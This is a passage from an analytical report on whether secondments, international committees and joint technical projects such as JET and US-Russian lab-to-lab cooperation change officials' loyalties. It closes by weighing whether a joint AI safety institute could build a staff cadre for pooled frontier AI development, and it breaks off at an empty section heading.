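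These departures are weak evidence about loyalty to Europe. Trondal and colleagues had reasoned that the officials whom the Commission changed most would struggle most to fit in again at home and would continue their careers elsewhere. That may have happened in some cases, but only three of the 16 went to international organizations, and interviewees talked much more about dull jobs and missed promotions than about having outgrown their country.

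The Ministry of Agriculture's record suggests that an employer can improve retention. Seven of its eight former secondees still worked there. If those eight are part of the 43, the rate for all the other employers was 20 of 35, or 57 per cent. Interviewees said that the ministry had a more consistent policy for its secondees, and that some had returned to a promotion in a post that suited their experience. Eight people are too few to prove that the policy worked. Agriculture is also one of the Dutch ministries most involved with the EU, so it had more jobs in which knowledge of Brussels was useful.

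Experts who stay in Brussels after a secondment may already have been moving towards a career in EU institutions. *How to become a Seconded National Expert for the European Commission* (2020), published by EGU, a European association of earth scientists, is an interview with Nicolas, an engineer whose secondment led to a contract with an EU agency and a permanent move to Brussels. Before the secondment, he had coordinated a land-mapping programme of the European Environment Agency and worked at the Commission's research centre in Italy. If a survey had found him strongly loyal to the EU afterwards, that would have been weak evidence that the secondment had made him so.

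### An address book and its expiry date

Former secondees also had less frequent contact with the Commission than those still in post, although contacts should be easier to keep than a loyalty. Among Dutch secondees in post, 67 per cent were in touch at least weekly with colleagues in other Commission departments, while 22 per cent of former secondees had weekly contact with anyone in the Commission. Weekly contact with Dutch ministries outside their own field was more common among former secondees, at 40 per cent compared with 5 per cent of those in post.

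The researchers asked former secondees about their contacts both in their present jobs and during their time in Brussels, so for contacts, though not for loyalty, they could also compare each person's answers for the two periods. The typical former secondee remembered monthly contact with Dutch officials in the same field during the posting and now had weekly contact. Contact with officials in that field from other member states had fallen from monthly to yearly. The figures for the posting rely on memory, which disappointment may have distorted, but the changes agree with the comparison between the groups.

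Suvarierol and van den Berg conclude that former secondees' networks "fade quickly", but their own figures suggest a slower decline. In the published chapter, 27.5 per cent of former secondees used their Commission network at least once a month, 25 per cent once a year and 17.5 per cent never, which leaves 30 per cent unaccounted for. In Suvarierol and van den Berg's manuscript, the 27.5 per cent used it once a month, not "at least" once a month. The missing 30 per cent would then be those who used it weekly or daily, and well over half would have used it at least monthly. This reading fits better with the 22 per cent who had weekly contact with the Commission.

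Whether former secondees kept using their contacts depended mostly on their next job. Those whose work still involved the Commission found their networks very valuable. Others had no professional reason to call and kept up a few friendships. Some found that their contacts had left Brussels too, and they had no new address for them. Even they thought that knowing how the Commission works would help them build a new network quickly if a job required it.

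These friendships sometimes benefited the individual in ways the ministry didn't see. One former secondee enjoyed knowing about an issue before the boss did. Another got information that nobody else in the organization could get, though it was often more useful to colleagues than to the secondee.

This moderately supports the idea that members of a cadre would stay in touch, but gives less reason to think they would be available later. People who have worked together can keep in contact for years if their next jobs give them a reason to. But the Dutch researchers could reach only 56 per cent of the former Commission officials they looked for, most of whom had left within the previous five years. An organization that hoped to call on its former staff would at least have to keep a list of them.

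### The survey of returnees

The Research Council of Norway's *The Role of Temporary Agents in European Political Order* describes a project with a grant of 45,000 kroner, a few thousand euros. The project aimed to compare secondees in the Commission with those in the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. It also aimed to set up "the first comprehensive survey" of secondees after their return, to find out whether any socialization persisted, how much and for how long. The applicant expected such mobile people to be hard to follow, and planned to reach them through the secondees' association and the EU's personnel selection office.

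The description's claim that earlier research had ignored returnees is slightly unfair to the Dutch study. No results from the survey of returnees are known to have been published. The survey may still have been carried out, but there are no findings available to compare with the Dutch ones.

Research on careers also leaves open whether secondees' loyalties last after they return home. In *Seconded National Experts and global mobility*, Renshaw, Parry and Dickmann (2017) looked at how to manage secondments well. They compared secondees in EU bodies with other types of employees working abroad, and argued that secondees are a distinct group that research on international careers had neglected. They also argued that personnel managers need to take account of secondees' peculiar position if the posting is to achieve what the official and the organization want from it.

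Other researchers have data over time, but not on the same secondees. Fleischer's *Oil in the Wheels of the Executive Order* studies what governments hope to gain from secondments, using figures on how many officials Germany and Norway sent to different EU bodies over the years, but it doesn't follow individuals. Murdoch and colleagues followed individuals from 2008 to 2014, but these were Commission officials still in their jobs.

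No known study has questioned the same people before, during and after a secondment. The Dutch researchers came closest. In 2006, they had answers from 46 serving secondees, whom they had contacted by e-mail. Under the four-year limit then in force, nearly all of them would have left by 2010. Nobody seems to have asked them the loyalty question again, which would have shown how many of the 70 per cent who felt loyal to the Commission still did once they worked for someone else.

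## National officials who meet in international committees

After her secondment, Mette may still fly to Brussels a few times a year as Denmark's delegate on a committee about solvents. She would meet many of the same people, but her ministry in Copenhagen would now write her instructions and expect a report the next morning. Many more officials meet foreign colleagues in this way than go on secondment, and staff from governments' AI safety institutes already do so through an international network.

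If contact with foreign colleagues changes loyalties, delegates like her should change too, though perhaps more slowly than secondees. If loyalty mainly depends on whom an official works for, delegates should change very little, however often they meet.

### The ambassadors' committee

The member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies have some of the closest contact of any delegates. They live in Brussels but work for their own governments. Every week they meet in a committee called COREPER, which prepares decisions for the Council, where national ministers adopt EU laws. Lewis conducted 118 interviews about COREPER between 1996 and 2003, 31 of them with ambassadors or deputies and most of the rest with their advisers and specialists.

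Newcomers told him that they had first seen their colleagues as opponents, and then found that reading out their instructions achieved little. They learned unwritten rules: a delegate shouldn't push for a vote, should help a colleague who has a real difficulty at home, and should drop a demand that has convinced nobody.

Ambassadors also helped each other get new instructions from their governments. One said that to get them, "we have to show [the capital] we have a black eye", so colleagues sometimes exaggerated their opposition for an ambassador to report home. Dietrich von Kyaw, the German ambassador, joked that people at home called him the *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor) instead of the *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative).

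But Lewis found no transfer of loyalty. The ambassadors said they had to both represent their states and reach agreement, and they rarely saw these duties as conflicting. Lewis concluded that the committee's norms had widened their national identities without replacing them. The added loyalty was fairly narrow, since an ambassador can care deeply about keeping the Council's work moving without wanting the EU to have more power.

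### Votes for foreigners

Lewis tested this on a 1994 directive that let EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the EU they lived. The Maastricht Treaty had set a deadline of 31 December for the detailed rules. In opinion polls, 41 per cent of EU citizens opposed the idea, more than opposed any other EU action. The decision had to be unanimous, so any member state could have blocked it, and six wanted exemptions.

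| Country | What it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | A minimum period of residence, because citizens of other EU states made up about 30 per cent of the electorate | Accepted |
| Denmark | Three years' residence, which it already required of foreign voters | Dropped |
| France | To exclude local offices that help to elect the Senate | Accepted |
| France | A cap of 20 per cent on council seats for other EU citizens in places where they exceeded that share of voters | Dropped |
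| Greece | Luxembourg's exemption, applied to single localities | Dropped |
| Austria | The same | Dropped |
| Belgium | An exemption for some communes, where new voters could upset the balance between language groups | Accepted |

The ambassadors settled the last points over a private lunch on 7 December. They discussed which arguments would persuade their ministers, then telephoned their capitals. According to Lewis's interviewees, the Belgian ambassador had convinced his French colleague that Belgium had a real problem. The French ambassador then persuaded his minister to accept Belgium's exemption and give up the French cap on seats. This is Lewis's best evidence for what Checkel calls normative suasion and, unlike the surveys, it concerns what officials did.

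Nobody threatened to use a veto, and Lewis argues that governments that were simply bargaining would have done so. This argument is weaker than it looks, partly because Lewis counts Austria among the states that could have threatened a veto. Austria joined the EU only in January 1995 and had no vote when ministers adopted the directive the month before. France had already won one of its two exemptions. Many capitals had also told their ambassadors to settle the matter quietly in COREPER, so an ambassador who gave way was partly following orders.

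The committee did not persuade everybody. When the Austrian ambassador asked for the logical argument against his request, von Kyaw, the chair, answered sharply that he didn't have to explain it. The French case is better evidence of persuasion, but it relies on diplomats' memories two to more than eight years later, and diplomats probably like to think that good arguments persuade them.

Portugal's behaviour shows how a delegate can follow a committee's norms and still defend national instructions. Many Portuguese citizens lived in other EU countries, so Portugal wanted as few exemptions as possible and had instructed its ambassador to reject any more. At the lunch, he told his colleagues he was confident that Lisbon would agree to abstain, and his foreign minister agreed after a long telephone call. An abstention doesn't block a unanimous decision, so Portugal could record its disagreement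 without stopping the others. The ambassador followed the norm against blocking an agreement that the others found reasonable, but he also cleared the change with his minister and never voted for the exemptions. He could have done all this without feeling any loyalty to Europe.

### Council working groups

In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe* (2005), Beyers studied the Council working groups, where lower-ranking officials negotiate draft laws before they go to COREPER. The project began in 1993, when the EU had 12 member states. It covered 141 "full-timers" from across the EU, mostly diplomats and ministry attachés living in Brussels, and 65 Belgian "part-timers", who worked in ministries at home and attended meetings occasionally.

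Beyers measured contact by the number of years an official had taken part, the share of working time the groups took up, and how often the official's group met. The part-timers had taken part for 11 years on average, about as long as the full-timers, but their contact was much lighter. Only 29 per cent of part-timers belonged to a group that met more than once a month, compared with 70 per cent of the Belgian full-timers and 87 per cent of the other full-timers.

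He then asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements about what a delegate should do. Five described a supranational role, such as developing a common policy or strengthening the European institutions. The other four described an intergovernmental role, such as defending the national position. Beyers scored the roles separately, so an official could hold both.

If contact created supranational roles, the full-timers should have scored higher on the first five statements. Beyers found no strong or consistent effect. Officials with earlier international experience were somewhat less attached to the intergovernmental role, but few other measures of contact made a difference. Part-timers who scored high on one role tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.36), while among the full-timers from all 12 countries there was almost no link (0.08). By a rough calculation, the difference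 between these correlations falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so it would be unwise to conclude that heavy contact makes officials less likely to combine the roles.

Domestic background predicted roles better, as it did in Hooghe's study of the Commission's permanent staff. Officials from countries with a pro-European elite were more supranational. Delegates from Britain, Denmark and Ireland, which joined in 1973, were less supranational than those from Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s. The earlier members' extra years had evidently not offset their greater initial scepticism.

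Belgian officials who thought their own administration prepared its positions poorly were also more supranational in outlook, particularly if they were part-timers. One Belgian said that delegates mostly worked without detailed instructions, and several said it was right to follow the Commission. Like the neglected Dutch secondees, these officials had little guidance from home to go against. Their outlook seems to owe as much to that lack of guidance as to anything they learned in Brussels.

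Beyers interviewed people only once, and Belgium was an unusual place to look for change, since its elite had long taken European integration for granted. Recruitment may also have hidden an effect of contact, because Belgian full-timers were more likely than part-timers to have worked for a political party or a minister's private office, and so may have arrived with firmer national ties. Belgium's foreign ministry seems to have seen a real risk of changed loyalties. After two postings abroad, or six to eight years, it brought its diplomats home for a few years, partly so that they would not "go native".

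### Experts who fly in

The Commission also invites national officials to expert committees, which advise it while it prepares proposals. A delegate might act as a representative of her government, as an independent expert or as a supranational agent who works for a common European solution. Trondal and Veggeland (2003) asked Norwegian and Swedish officials which of these roles they played. Most played more than one, and the supranational role tended to supplement the other two rather than replace them.

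The Swedes took on the supranational role more often, although the Norwegians, whose country stayed outside the EU, had nearly the same rights in these committees. In the survey, 38 per cent of the Swedes felt a fairly strong allegiance to the EU, compared with 8 per cent of the Norwegians (about two people). More than 80 per cent of each group felt such an allegiance to their own ministry or agency.

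Over 90 per cent of officials in both Sweden and Norway wanted more cooperation with the EU in their own policy field, but only 63 per cent of the Swedes and half of the Norwegians wanted more in general. A food inspector, for example, may want common food rules because she thinks they work, without wanting a common budget.

Some evidence suggested that contact mattered. Swedish officials who often met other members informally felt more attached to their profession and to the EU, though the link with the EU was weaker. One experienced Norwegian official reported sometimes presenting the committee's view at home. But officials who already like a committee may seek out more of its informal meetings, and where a Swedish official worked made at least as much difference. Those in ministries paid more attention to their political leaders, while those in the more independent agencies relied more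 on their expertise.

### Why the ambassadors stand out

Frequent meetings alone can't explain why Lewis found more socialization than Beyers, because Beyers's full-timers also met often. COREPER covers more subjects than a single-subject working group, which gives its members more chances to trade favors. An ambassador who gives way on fishing quotas this week may need help from the same colleagues on transport next month.

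COREPER is also more insulated from the capitals. It doesn't admit experts from national ministries, whom one official called "spies", and the ambassadors have a say in their own instructions. The expert committees are free in a different way, since about two thirds of the Norwegians on them seldom or never had instructions, and their subjects were often too technical to matter much politically. Trondal (2000), in *Multiple Institutional Embeddedness in Europe*, likewise argued that these committees weaken the foreign ministry's role in coordinating national positions, while Council working groups strengthen it.

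The effect of long service is less certain. COREPER members stay for about five years on average, and some for more than ten, which gives them time to learn the committee's rules. Yet among the officials Beyers studied, many of whom had served longer than that, years of involvement did little to predict who adopted a supranational role.

All these effects are probably weaker when a subject is politically contested. Local voting rights were unpopular, but governments had already agreed on the principle and wanted to avoid a public argument over the details. Lewis doubted that the French would be as open to persuasion about the Middle East. He also expected ambassadors to go back to plain bargaining if COREPER lost its privacy or its broad agenda.

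Researchers who studied the same kind of committee have also disagreed. In a study of Danish and Swedish officials in Council working groups, Trondal concluded that those who took part more intensively did change their roles, but only partly. Beyers had suggested that an earlier study by Trondal differed from his own because Europe was newer to the officials in it. The same explanation may apply here, at least to the Swedes. Beyers and Trondal (2004) compared Belgian and Swedish officials and argued that institutions at home considerably shape the roles delegates adopt.

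*The many faces of EU committee governance* (Egeberg, Schaefer and Trondal, 2003) found that delegates had several loyalties in every kind of committee. But they behaved much more like government representatives in the Council's groups, and in the committees that oversee how the Commission carries out EU law, than in the Commission's expert committees. Delegates may have been doing what each job required, since the Council's groups exist to negotiate between states and the expert committees to give advice.

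Lewis and Beyers also disagree partly because they measured different things. Lewis looked for respect for a committee's unwritten rules, while Beyers looked for agreement with statements about what Europe needs. An ambassador might respect the unwritten rules, for example by never pushing for a vote, and still see no reason to strengthen the European institutions.

Most of the full-time Dutch secondees in post felt strong loyalty to the Commission and few to their national government, while 72 per cent of the Swedish delegates felt a fairly strong allegiance to their political leaders at home. The surveys used different questions and covered different nationalities, so the size of the gap is unreliable. But Beyers's full-time delegates had years of intense contact and still didn't become clearly more supranational, which suggests that a change in who gives an official her instructions matters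 more than extra meetings. Regular meetings may still teach delegates how to reach agreement with one another.

### When the meetings moved online

In mid-March 2020, the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings in the Council. *A New Paradigm for EU Diplomacy?* (2020) reports that there are normally 143 meetings of ministers and 200 of ambassadors a year, plus hundreds of working group meetings. If personal contact sustains the committees' norms, cooperation should have become harder.

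The European Policy Centre's *Governing in times of social distancing* reported that online summits of EU leaders seemed to make negotiations longer and private conversations between two governments harder. But the leaders were also arguing about how to pay for a pandemic, so the online format was probably only part of the problem. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, an unfinished conference paper on Council lunches, found that the lunches were mainly useful for discussing controversial subjects openly. The ambassadors used their lunch in December 1994 this way, and it is hard to do the same on a video call that somebody could be recording.

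*Taking trust online*, Eggeling and Versloot's study based on fieldwork in the Council between 2018 and 2021, found that digital tools did not in themselves damage trust between diplomats. Diplomats could carry existing trust into online meetings but could not easily build new trust there. A group that had met for years could therefore cope with a period online better than a group of strangers.

This research concerns trust and the pace of negotiations, which may change while loyalties stay the same. As of 2026, no one seems to have asked delegates the same questions about loyalty before and after their meetings moved online. The Council may also have been changing before the pandemic, so online meetings would not necessarily explain a decline in cooperation after 2020. Several researchers had already questioned how strongly the Council socializes its members and pointed to growing disagreement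 within it.

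## Scientists and engineers in joint technical projects

Most of the officials in these studies drafted or negotiated rules. A joint AI safety institute would mainly employ scientists and engineers, who may feel more attached to a profession or a project than to any employer. Strong professional loyalty was about as common among Dutch secondees after the posting as during it.

A physicist who cares about her field will want a measurement to be right whichever country it favours. But her professional standards don't cover which government should see it first, or what to do if her own government orders her to stop working with a foreign colleague. Joint technical work could therefore help colleagues trust one another and do their jobs better without giving them any authority to continue when their governments disagree.

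### Differences on a space mission

In *Launching Europe* (1995), Stacia Zabusky argued that cooperation on a shared technical task doesn't require nationality to become unimportant. The book is the first ethnography (a study based on observing people in their own surroundings) of the European Space Agency, through which European states run joint space missions. In her account, people on the agency's science missions cooperated without merging their interests. They kept negotiating and arguing over their differences, many of which they could not reconcile.

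Zabusky traced these differences to the way Europe divides the work of a mission, among specialists because it is big science and among states because of European integration. Suppose an Italian institute builds a satellite's detector and a Dutch institute builds its power supply. If the detector needs more power than the Dutch team planned for, the engineers have to solve the technical problem and also settle which country's institute will pay for the redesign. Such arguments would keep reminding them which country each of them came from.

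Participants also use their differences, according to Zabusky. The Dutch engineer might strengthen her objection by saying that her funders at home won't pay for a second design. Her colleagues would then have a reason to treat her as the Dutch representative next time, even if she thinks of herself as an electrical engineer.

If Zabusky is right, a team can do demanding technical work together without a common loyalty. That is encouraging for a joint project, but everyone on a space mission wants the satellite to work. People might find it much harder to work together despite their differences if one state could gain by getting the results before the others. *A Rocket to Protect*, based on two years of more recent fieldwork in the European space sector, also links the form of collaboration there to relations between states.

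### Weapons designers who became co-authors

American and Russian nuclear weapons scientists had more to overcome, since they had spent their careers designing weapons for use against each other's countries. They began working together in 1988 on an experiment to improve the measurement of nuclear explosions. Roth (2016) reports in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* that Viktor Mikhailov, who later ran Russia's atomic energy ministry, thought the experiment's real benefit was the chance to talk to American physicists.

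In 1990, Mikhailov invited American weapons scientists to the secret cities that housed the Soviet laboratories. When they arrived, their hosts already had proposals for joint research. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, struggled to get his government's permission to respond. According to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, he persuaded the US energy secretary only in December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed. Hecker recalled in Stanford FSI's *Nuclear cooperation essential* that both governments then approved an exchange of visits between laboratory directors, which took place in February 1992.

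The scientists called what followed lab-to-lab cooperation. Hecker later edited a two-volume book about it, *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), with testimonies from more than 100 American and Russian participants. In the epilogue, he explains that science came before security. Doing experiments together let each side see that the other was competent. Professional respect made trust easier, and trust later helped them work on more sensitive problems.

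Scientists in the joint projects produced some of the strongest magnetic fields ever made, studied plutonium and improved computer models. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart in the closed city of Sarov published or presented more than 400 papers.

Under a January 1993 agreement, the laboratories also began to protect Russian nuclear material from theft. Scientists from both countries looked for weaknesses at Russian sites, designed equipment and improved the physical defences. They started at Sarov and at the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre. After these successes, the Russian navy and rocket forces let Americans help secure sites that stored warheads.

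Both sides also had practical reasons to cooperate. The Russian laboratories were short of money, and the Americans feared that somebody might steal or sell nuclear material. These interests could explain why the work began without any change in how the scientists felt about each other. Trust seems to have mattered more at the naval sites, where a Russian admiral took a serious personal risk by letting in people from American weapons laboratories.

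### What they kept from each other

The navy at first admitted only a few Americans and required them to keep the work secret. Byron Gardner, who led the American side of the site upgrades, said his team could not discuss their work even with colleagues at their own laboratories or with officials in Washington outside the programme. They protected the information as if it were classified, although it was not.

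Senior US officials had approved the arrangement. Rose Gottemoeller, then responsible for nuclear nonproliferation at the energy department, had "moved mountains" to get it through, in Gardner's words. His team could therefore keep its promise to the Russians, even if that meant being less open with its own side, and still obey its government. We can't tell from this episode which the team would have chosen if the promise and its government's orders had conflicted.

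PONARS Eurasia's *Doomed to Cooperate* notes that the scientists worked within each country's rules on nuclear secrecy, and Hecker maintains that neither side gave away national security information. An outsider can hardly check his claim, and a participant who knew of a leak would be unlikely to mention it in a book.

Hecker writes that the scientists found each other "equally loyal and patriotic toward our countries", and he does not claim that anyone's loyalty changed. Their loyalty seems to have been part of why they got on. An American who would never discuss warhead design, and assumed that his Russian colleague wouldn't either, could be frank with him about locks and alarms. This kind of trust requires only that each person can predict what the other will refuse to discuss.

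The testimonies are limited as evidence because they come from participants in the programme, who overwhelmingly call for more of it. Scientists who came away suspicious had less reason to write a chapter. Roth did not take part, but he relies mostly on the same testimonies. The papers and the security equipment are firmer evidence because people who weren't there can inspect them. They establish that the scientists could work together competently, but not how much they trusted each other.

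Hecker's largest claim is that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. He says nobody stole or sold a nuclear weapon, and only minimal amounts of nuclear material went missing. Roth thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be significantly higher without the cooperation. That is plausible, but the Russian government had its own strong reasons to guard its weapons, so it is hard to say how much credit the scientists deserve.

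### How the governments ended it

The cooperation was declining before 2014, which Hecker attributes to the two governments wanting different things from it. After the crisis in Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments refused to authorize meetings between their weapons scientists or to let them attend each other's conferences.

The United States was willing to continue joint work on security but withheld approval for work on science and nuclear energy, which Russia still wanted. Russia no longer wanted security cooperation that focused on its own nuclear complex. Each government treated the work the other wanted as a favour. In 2016, Russia suspended agreements on eliminating plutonium and on nuclear energy research, and ended an arrangement to study converting its research reactors to safer fuel. Roth considered the practical effect negligible, partly because some of this work had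 finished or never started.

Hecker had planned the book with Evgeny Avrorin and Rady Ilkaev, the former directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories, as a single work in English and Russian. In 2015, they told him that political circumstances "would no longer allow" this. They planned a Russian edition with their own introductions instead. The men could not publish the book jointly, even though they had worked together for two decades and there is no sign that they had fallen out.

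Hecker, the best-known advocate of the cooperation, believes that the good will between the scientists survived and that both countries still had the necessary talent. He may be right, although good will is hard to measure once people are no longer allowed to meet. He proposes that the two governments give the laboratories joint tasks again, so even he assumes that the scientists need their governments' permission.

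That permission mattered so much partly because the scientists had no common employer. They worked for their national laboratories throughout and visited each other, so they were more like committee delegates than secondees. A project with its own site, director and budget might be harder to stop.

### One machine, three sets of terms

The Joint European Torus, or JET, had all of these. It is a doughnut-shaped machine at Culham in Oxfordshire, in which magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The European Community set up the project in 1978 for 12 years and extended it three times, to the end of 1999. The project's members included the Community, national research bodies from across Europe, and the host, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA).

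JET's director managed everyone on the project team, but JET did not employ them. The Court of First Instance's *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004) describes three groups that worked side by side. The salaries in the table come from Watts's *Scientists in pay dispute win support* (1992).

| Staff | Employer | Pay | Prospects after JET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most British team members | UKAEA | £15,000 to £25,000 in 1992 | Continued employment by the UKAEA, which was making severe cuts by 1997 |
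| Team members from other countries | The European Commission, on temporary contracts | £30,000 to £50,000 in 1992 | A "return ticket", meaning a promise of a job from the national body that had sponsored them |
| Contract workers | Outside companies, on contracts that JET renewed yearly | Less than Commission staff | No guarantee |

Watson (1997) reports in *Gloomy future for EU nuclear fusion project* that the British authorities had insisted on keeping their own staff in the UKAEA's employment. The UKAEA said that it paid them much the same as its other employees and as scientists elsewhere in Britain. That was a reasonable comparison for a British employer, but its staff at JET naturally compared themselves with the people they worked beside, who earned twice as much for the same work.

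### The dispute in court

British staff at JET lost their first case over unequal treatment, *Ainsworth v Commission and Council* (1987). The European Court of Justice held that JET needed an objective reason to treat people differently according to which organization had supplied them, and it found one in the project's limited life and the UKAEA's special position as host. Two months later, Lord Beswick asked in the House of Lords whether half pay for British scientists was not "quite intolerable" (Hansard, 1987).

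The ruling left British physicists one possible way to qualify for a Commission contract, which was to find another country's research body to sponsor them. JET's director feared that staff would try this, and in 1987 he introduced a rule that anyone who wanted to change employer had to resign and leave the project before applying again.

Peter Stott, who had led one of JET's experimental divisions since 1981, tried anyway. He got a promise of future employment from the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden. The Commission accepted in court that a sponsor need not have employed someone before, so a British scientist could in principle come to JET on Sweden's behalf without having worked in Sweden. But it argued that Stott would have to give up his post and compete for it again. The Court of First Instance's *Peter Esmond Stott v Commission of the European Communities* (1996) records that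 an official admitted a French-sponsored colleague could switch to a Belgian sponsor and keep his post. The court held that British staff must have the same freedom. It considered Stott's claim for compensation premature because the Commission still had to check whether he met the other conditions.

By then the dispute had spread beyond the courts. In 1990, 206 people signed a petition to the European Parliament. British staff held a series of one-day strikes in the summer of 1992, and an independent panel recommended giving them Commission contracts. The Parliament's budget committee later withheld 59 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) from the 1994 fusion budget until the parties found a solution, according to Europhysics News (1994).

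On the day of the Stott judgment in December 1996, the same court decided a larger case, *Altmann*, in favour of the British staff. It found that all team members, whoever employed them, worked only for JET, had come through the same competitions and earned promotion on merit. The reasons for treating them differently had lapsed, partly because a project planned for 12 years had lasted much longer. It also noted that the conflict had disrupted JET's work. But it awarded no damages because it did not think the breach was serious enough.

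In October 1998, the Community changed JET's rules so that new team members would be on secondment, with an allowance from JET. It could have put everyone on Commission contracts instead. The change dealt with the inequality by giving up the common employer that the British had wanted to join.

### Who could close JET

By 1999 the British staff's old claims threatened the whole project. The UKAEA was due to take over JET in January 2000, with the other national fusion organizations as partners. Some of these partners refused to sign until they knew the cost of compensating the staff, since the money might come out of Europe's fusion research budget. Physics Today's *JET's Continuation Could Be Stymied by Old Staff Dispute* quotes a UKAEA spokesman as saying that Germany and Italy effectively had a veto, because the project could not cover its costs without them. The staff had already rejected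 an offer of 9 million euros and 25 posts elsewhere, and 189 of them were suing for roughly 100 million.

In July, most of the 217 British workers at JET voted to accept a £16 million pay deal, an average of about £74,000 each. *British workers at JET accept pay deal* (Physics World, 1999) reported that the deal should allow research to continue beyond December.

It did not cover the contract workers, who in some years were about half of the people at JET. Of the 13 who brought the *Eagle* case, eight had worked there for more than ten years on contracts that JET could end at a month's notice. Contract workers ran four of JET's groups and services. The court ruled in 2004 that they had in practice belonged to the project team and that the Commission had committed "serious misconduct" by not offering them its own contracts. In 2007, it awarded more than 100 such workers almost £30 million,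 according to their barristers' announcement, Monckton Chambers' *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007). Another 110 workers sued too late, and the General Court rejected their appeal in *Allen and Others v Commission* (2011).

JET did excellent science while its staff were on unequal pay. By 1999, it held the world records for fusion energy and fusion power, and its best ratio of power produced to power put in was 0.65. Unequal pay evidently did not prevent people from becoming very good at a difficult job together. Colleagues who let a contract worker run their group presumably trusted that person's judgment, though the court records contain little about personal relations.

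JET would also have been a good place to study loyalty, because people with different employers had entered through the same competitions and worked for the same director. If researchers had asked both groups whom they put first, they could have learned how much the employer matters when the workplace is the same, although the groups also differed in nationality. The court records show that the British staff fought for years to become European employees, but the change would have doubled their pay, so we can't infer that they felt European.

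The dispute supports the finding that equal treatment matters to secondees in the Commission. Staff who shared a purpose still split along employer lines when their employers offered very different terms. A joint institute that pays a British researcher half as much as an American colleague should expect the same split, even if the two get on well.

JET also had far more independence than the American and Russian laboratories, but its staff had no more power to keep it open. A British union representative said that the decision on whether to keep it open rested solely with its funders. The funders were arguing about money, and none had much to fear from another member's success in fusion. JET therefore can't show whether a common site and director would protect a project from a serious conflict between its member states.

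### Where the fusion scientists went

By the time of the settlement, about 18 per cent of JET's British staff had left in three years, and total staff had fallen by more than a quarter, to around 500. The Commission's employees had to leave by the end of 1999 because of the change in management. Jean Jacquinot, who had just become director, told Physics Today that only about a quarter of those who had already left were still in fusion research.

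Before the settlement, Physics World reported that most of the roughly 100 Commission employees still at JET would have moved to other EU posts by the end of the year. These moves kept staff with their employer rather than in their field, which suggests that technical staff do not always put their field first. But there may have been few fusion jobs to apply for, and an EU post offered good pay to people who already knew the institutions, so the moves may not reflect what they would have preferred.

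ITER, a larger international reactor meant to build on JET's results, was the obvious next employer for people trained at JET, but it was not yet ready to hire them. The United States had withdrawn from ITER in 1998, and the remaining partners were still planning a smaller and cheaper version. Under the plans for after 1999, a small permanent staff would look after JET, and scientists would come from their home laboratories to run experiments in four six-week blocks a year.

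## Whether a joint AI safety institute would train the staff for pooled development

When JET's staff had to find new jobs in 1999, the larger reactor that might have hired them existed only as a design. People who leave a joint AI safety institute could face a longer wait, because pooled development is only a proposal. Plans for joint safety institutes and for pooled development are both often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. These projects differ widely, and only some of them would have any use for a core of trained staff.

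### Some would study AI and others would build it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a joint institute that only does research, called the "AI Safety Project". It would have large computing resources, get access to companies' models by agreement, and recruit leading experts to find out how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports similar ideas from several people. Gary Marcus, a computer scientist, argues that such a body could take safety research further than any one company or country can. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK's institute, wanted a controlled, central place for research that doesn't have to make a profit. Holger Hoos, an AI professor, hopes for a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world.

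Other proposals would pool development from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes one shared facility to carry out frontier training runs, the enormous computations that produce the most capable models. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, propose a European body that would look for more trustworthy kinds of AI and could also train large models like today's. They estimate the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over three years and assume a staff of 3,000. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, developed this proposal into a blueprint in which the member countries keep ultimate control. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States lead a group of allies and companies, starting with a pilot project to train one frontier model.

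In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the AI company OpenAI, describes a plan that combines safety research with AI development. A coalition would first build secure chips and data centres, then speed up safety research and agree on how to make more capable systems safely. After that, it would pool computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human intelligence, and distribute the benefits. Brundage offers this as one scenario that deserves serious thought, and isn't sure it is the right plan overall.

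### Piecing the claim together

None of these proposals states outright that a joint institute would train the staff for pooled development. Brundage comes closest. He thinks that once companies check each other's safety work, there will be "some soft pressure to consolidate capabilities", because some teams and training methods will hold up better than others. But this pressure comes from comparing systems, and would exist even if the people comparing them disliked each other. His plan also assumes that several major companies and governments already intend to complete every step, so the safety stage doesn't have to persuade them.

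Trust comes up more often, but mostly as trust between organizations. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) suggests that openness by the British and American institutes would build trust with other institutes, which could lead to "more advanced collaboration in the future". Belfield expects governments and companies that begin with a pilot to gain confidence in the project before they spend more. Neither argument depends on individual staff forming new attachments.

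*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a body set up to develop or distribute frontier AI would probably do safety research as well, and could become a leading safety project with more resources. This would be the reverse of a safety institute growing into a development project.

The cadre claim is therefore a reconstruction. Suppose Canada lends an engineer to a joint AI safety institute for three years. For the claim to hold, she must spend enough time with her foreign colleagues to become attached to the institute, and then either stay or keep the attachment after she returns to Ottawa. She must act on that attachment when Canada and another member disagree. She must also know how to train large models and be able to pass a pooled project's security checks. And the governments must set up that project and give it real authority.

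### What the institutes do together now

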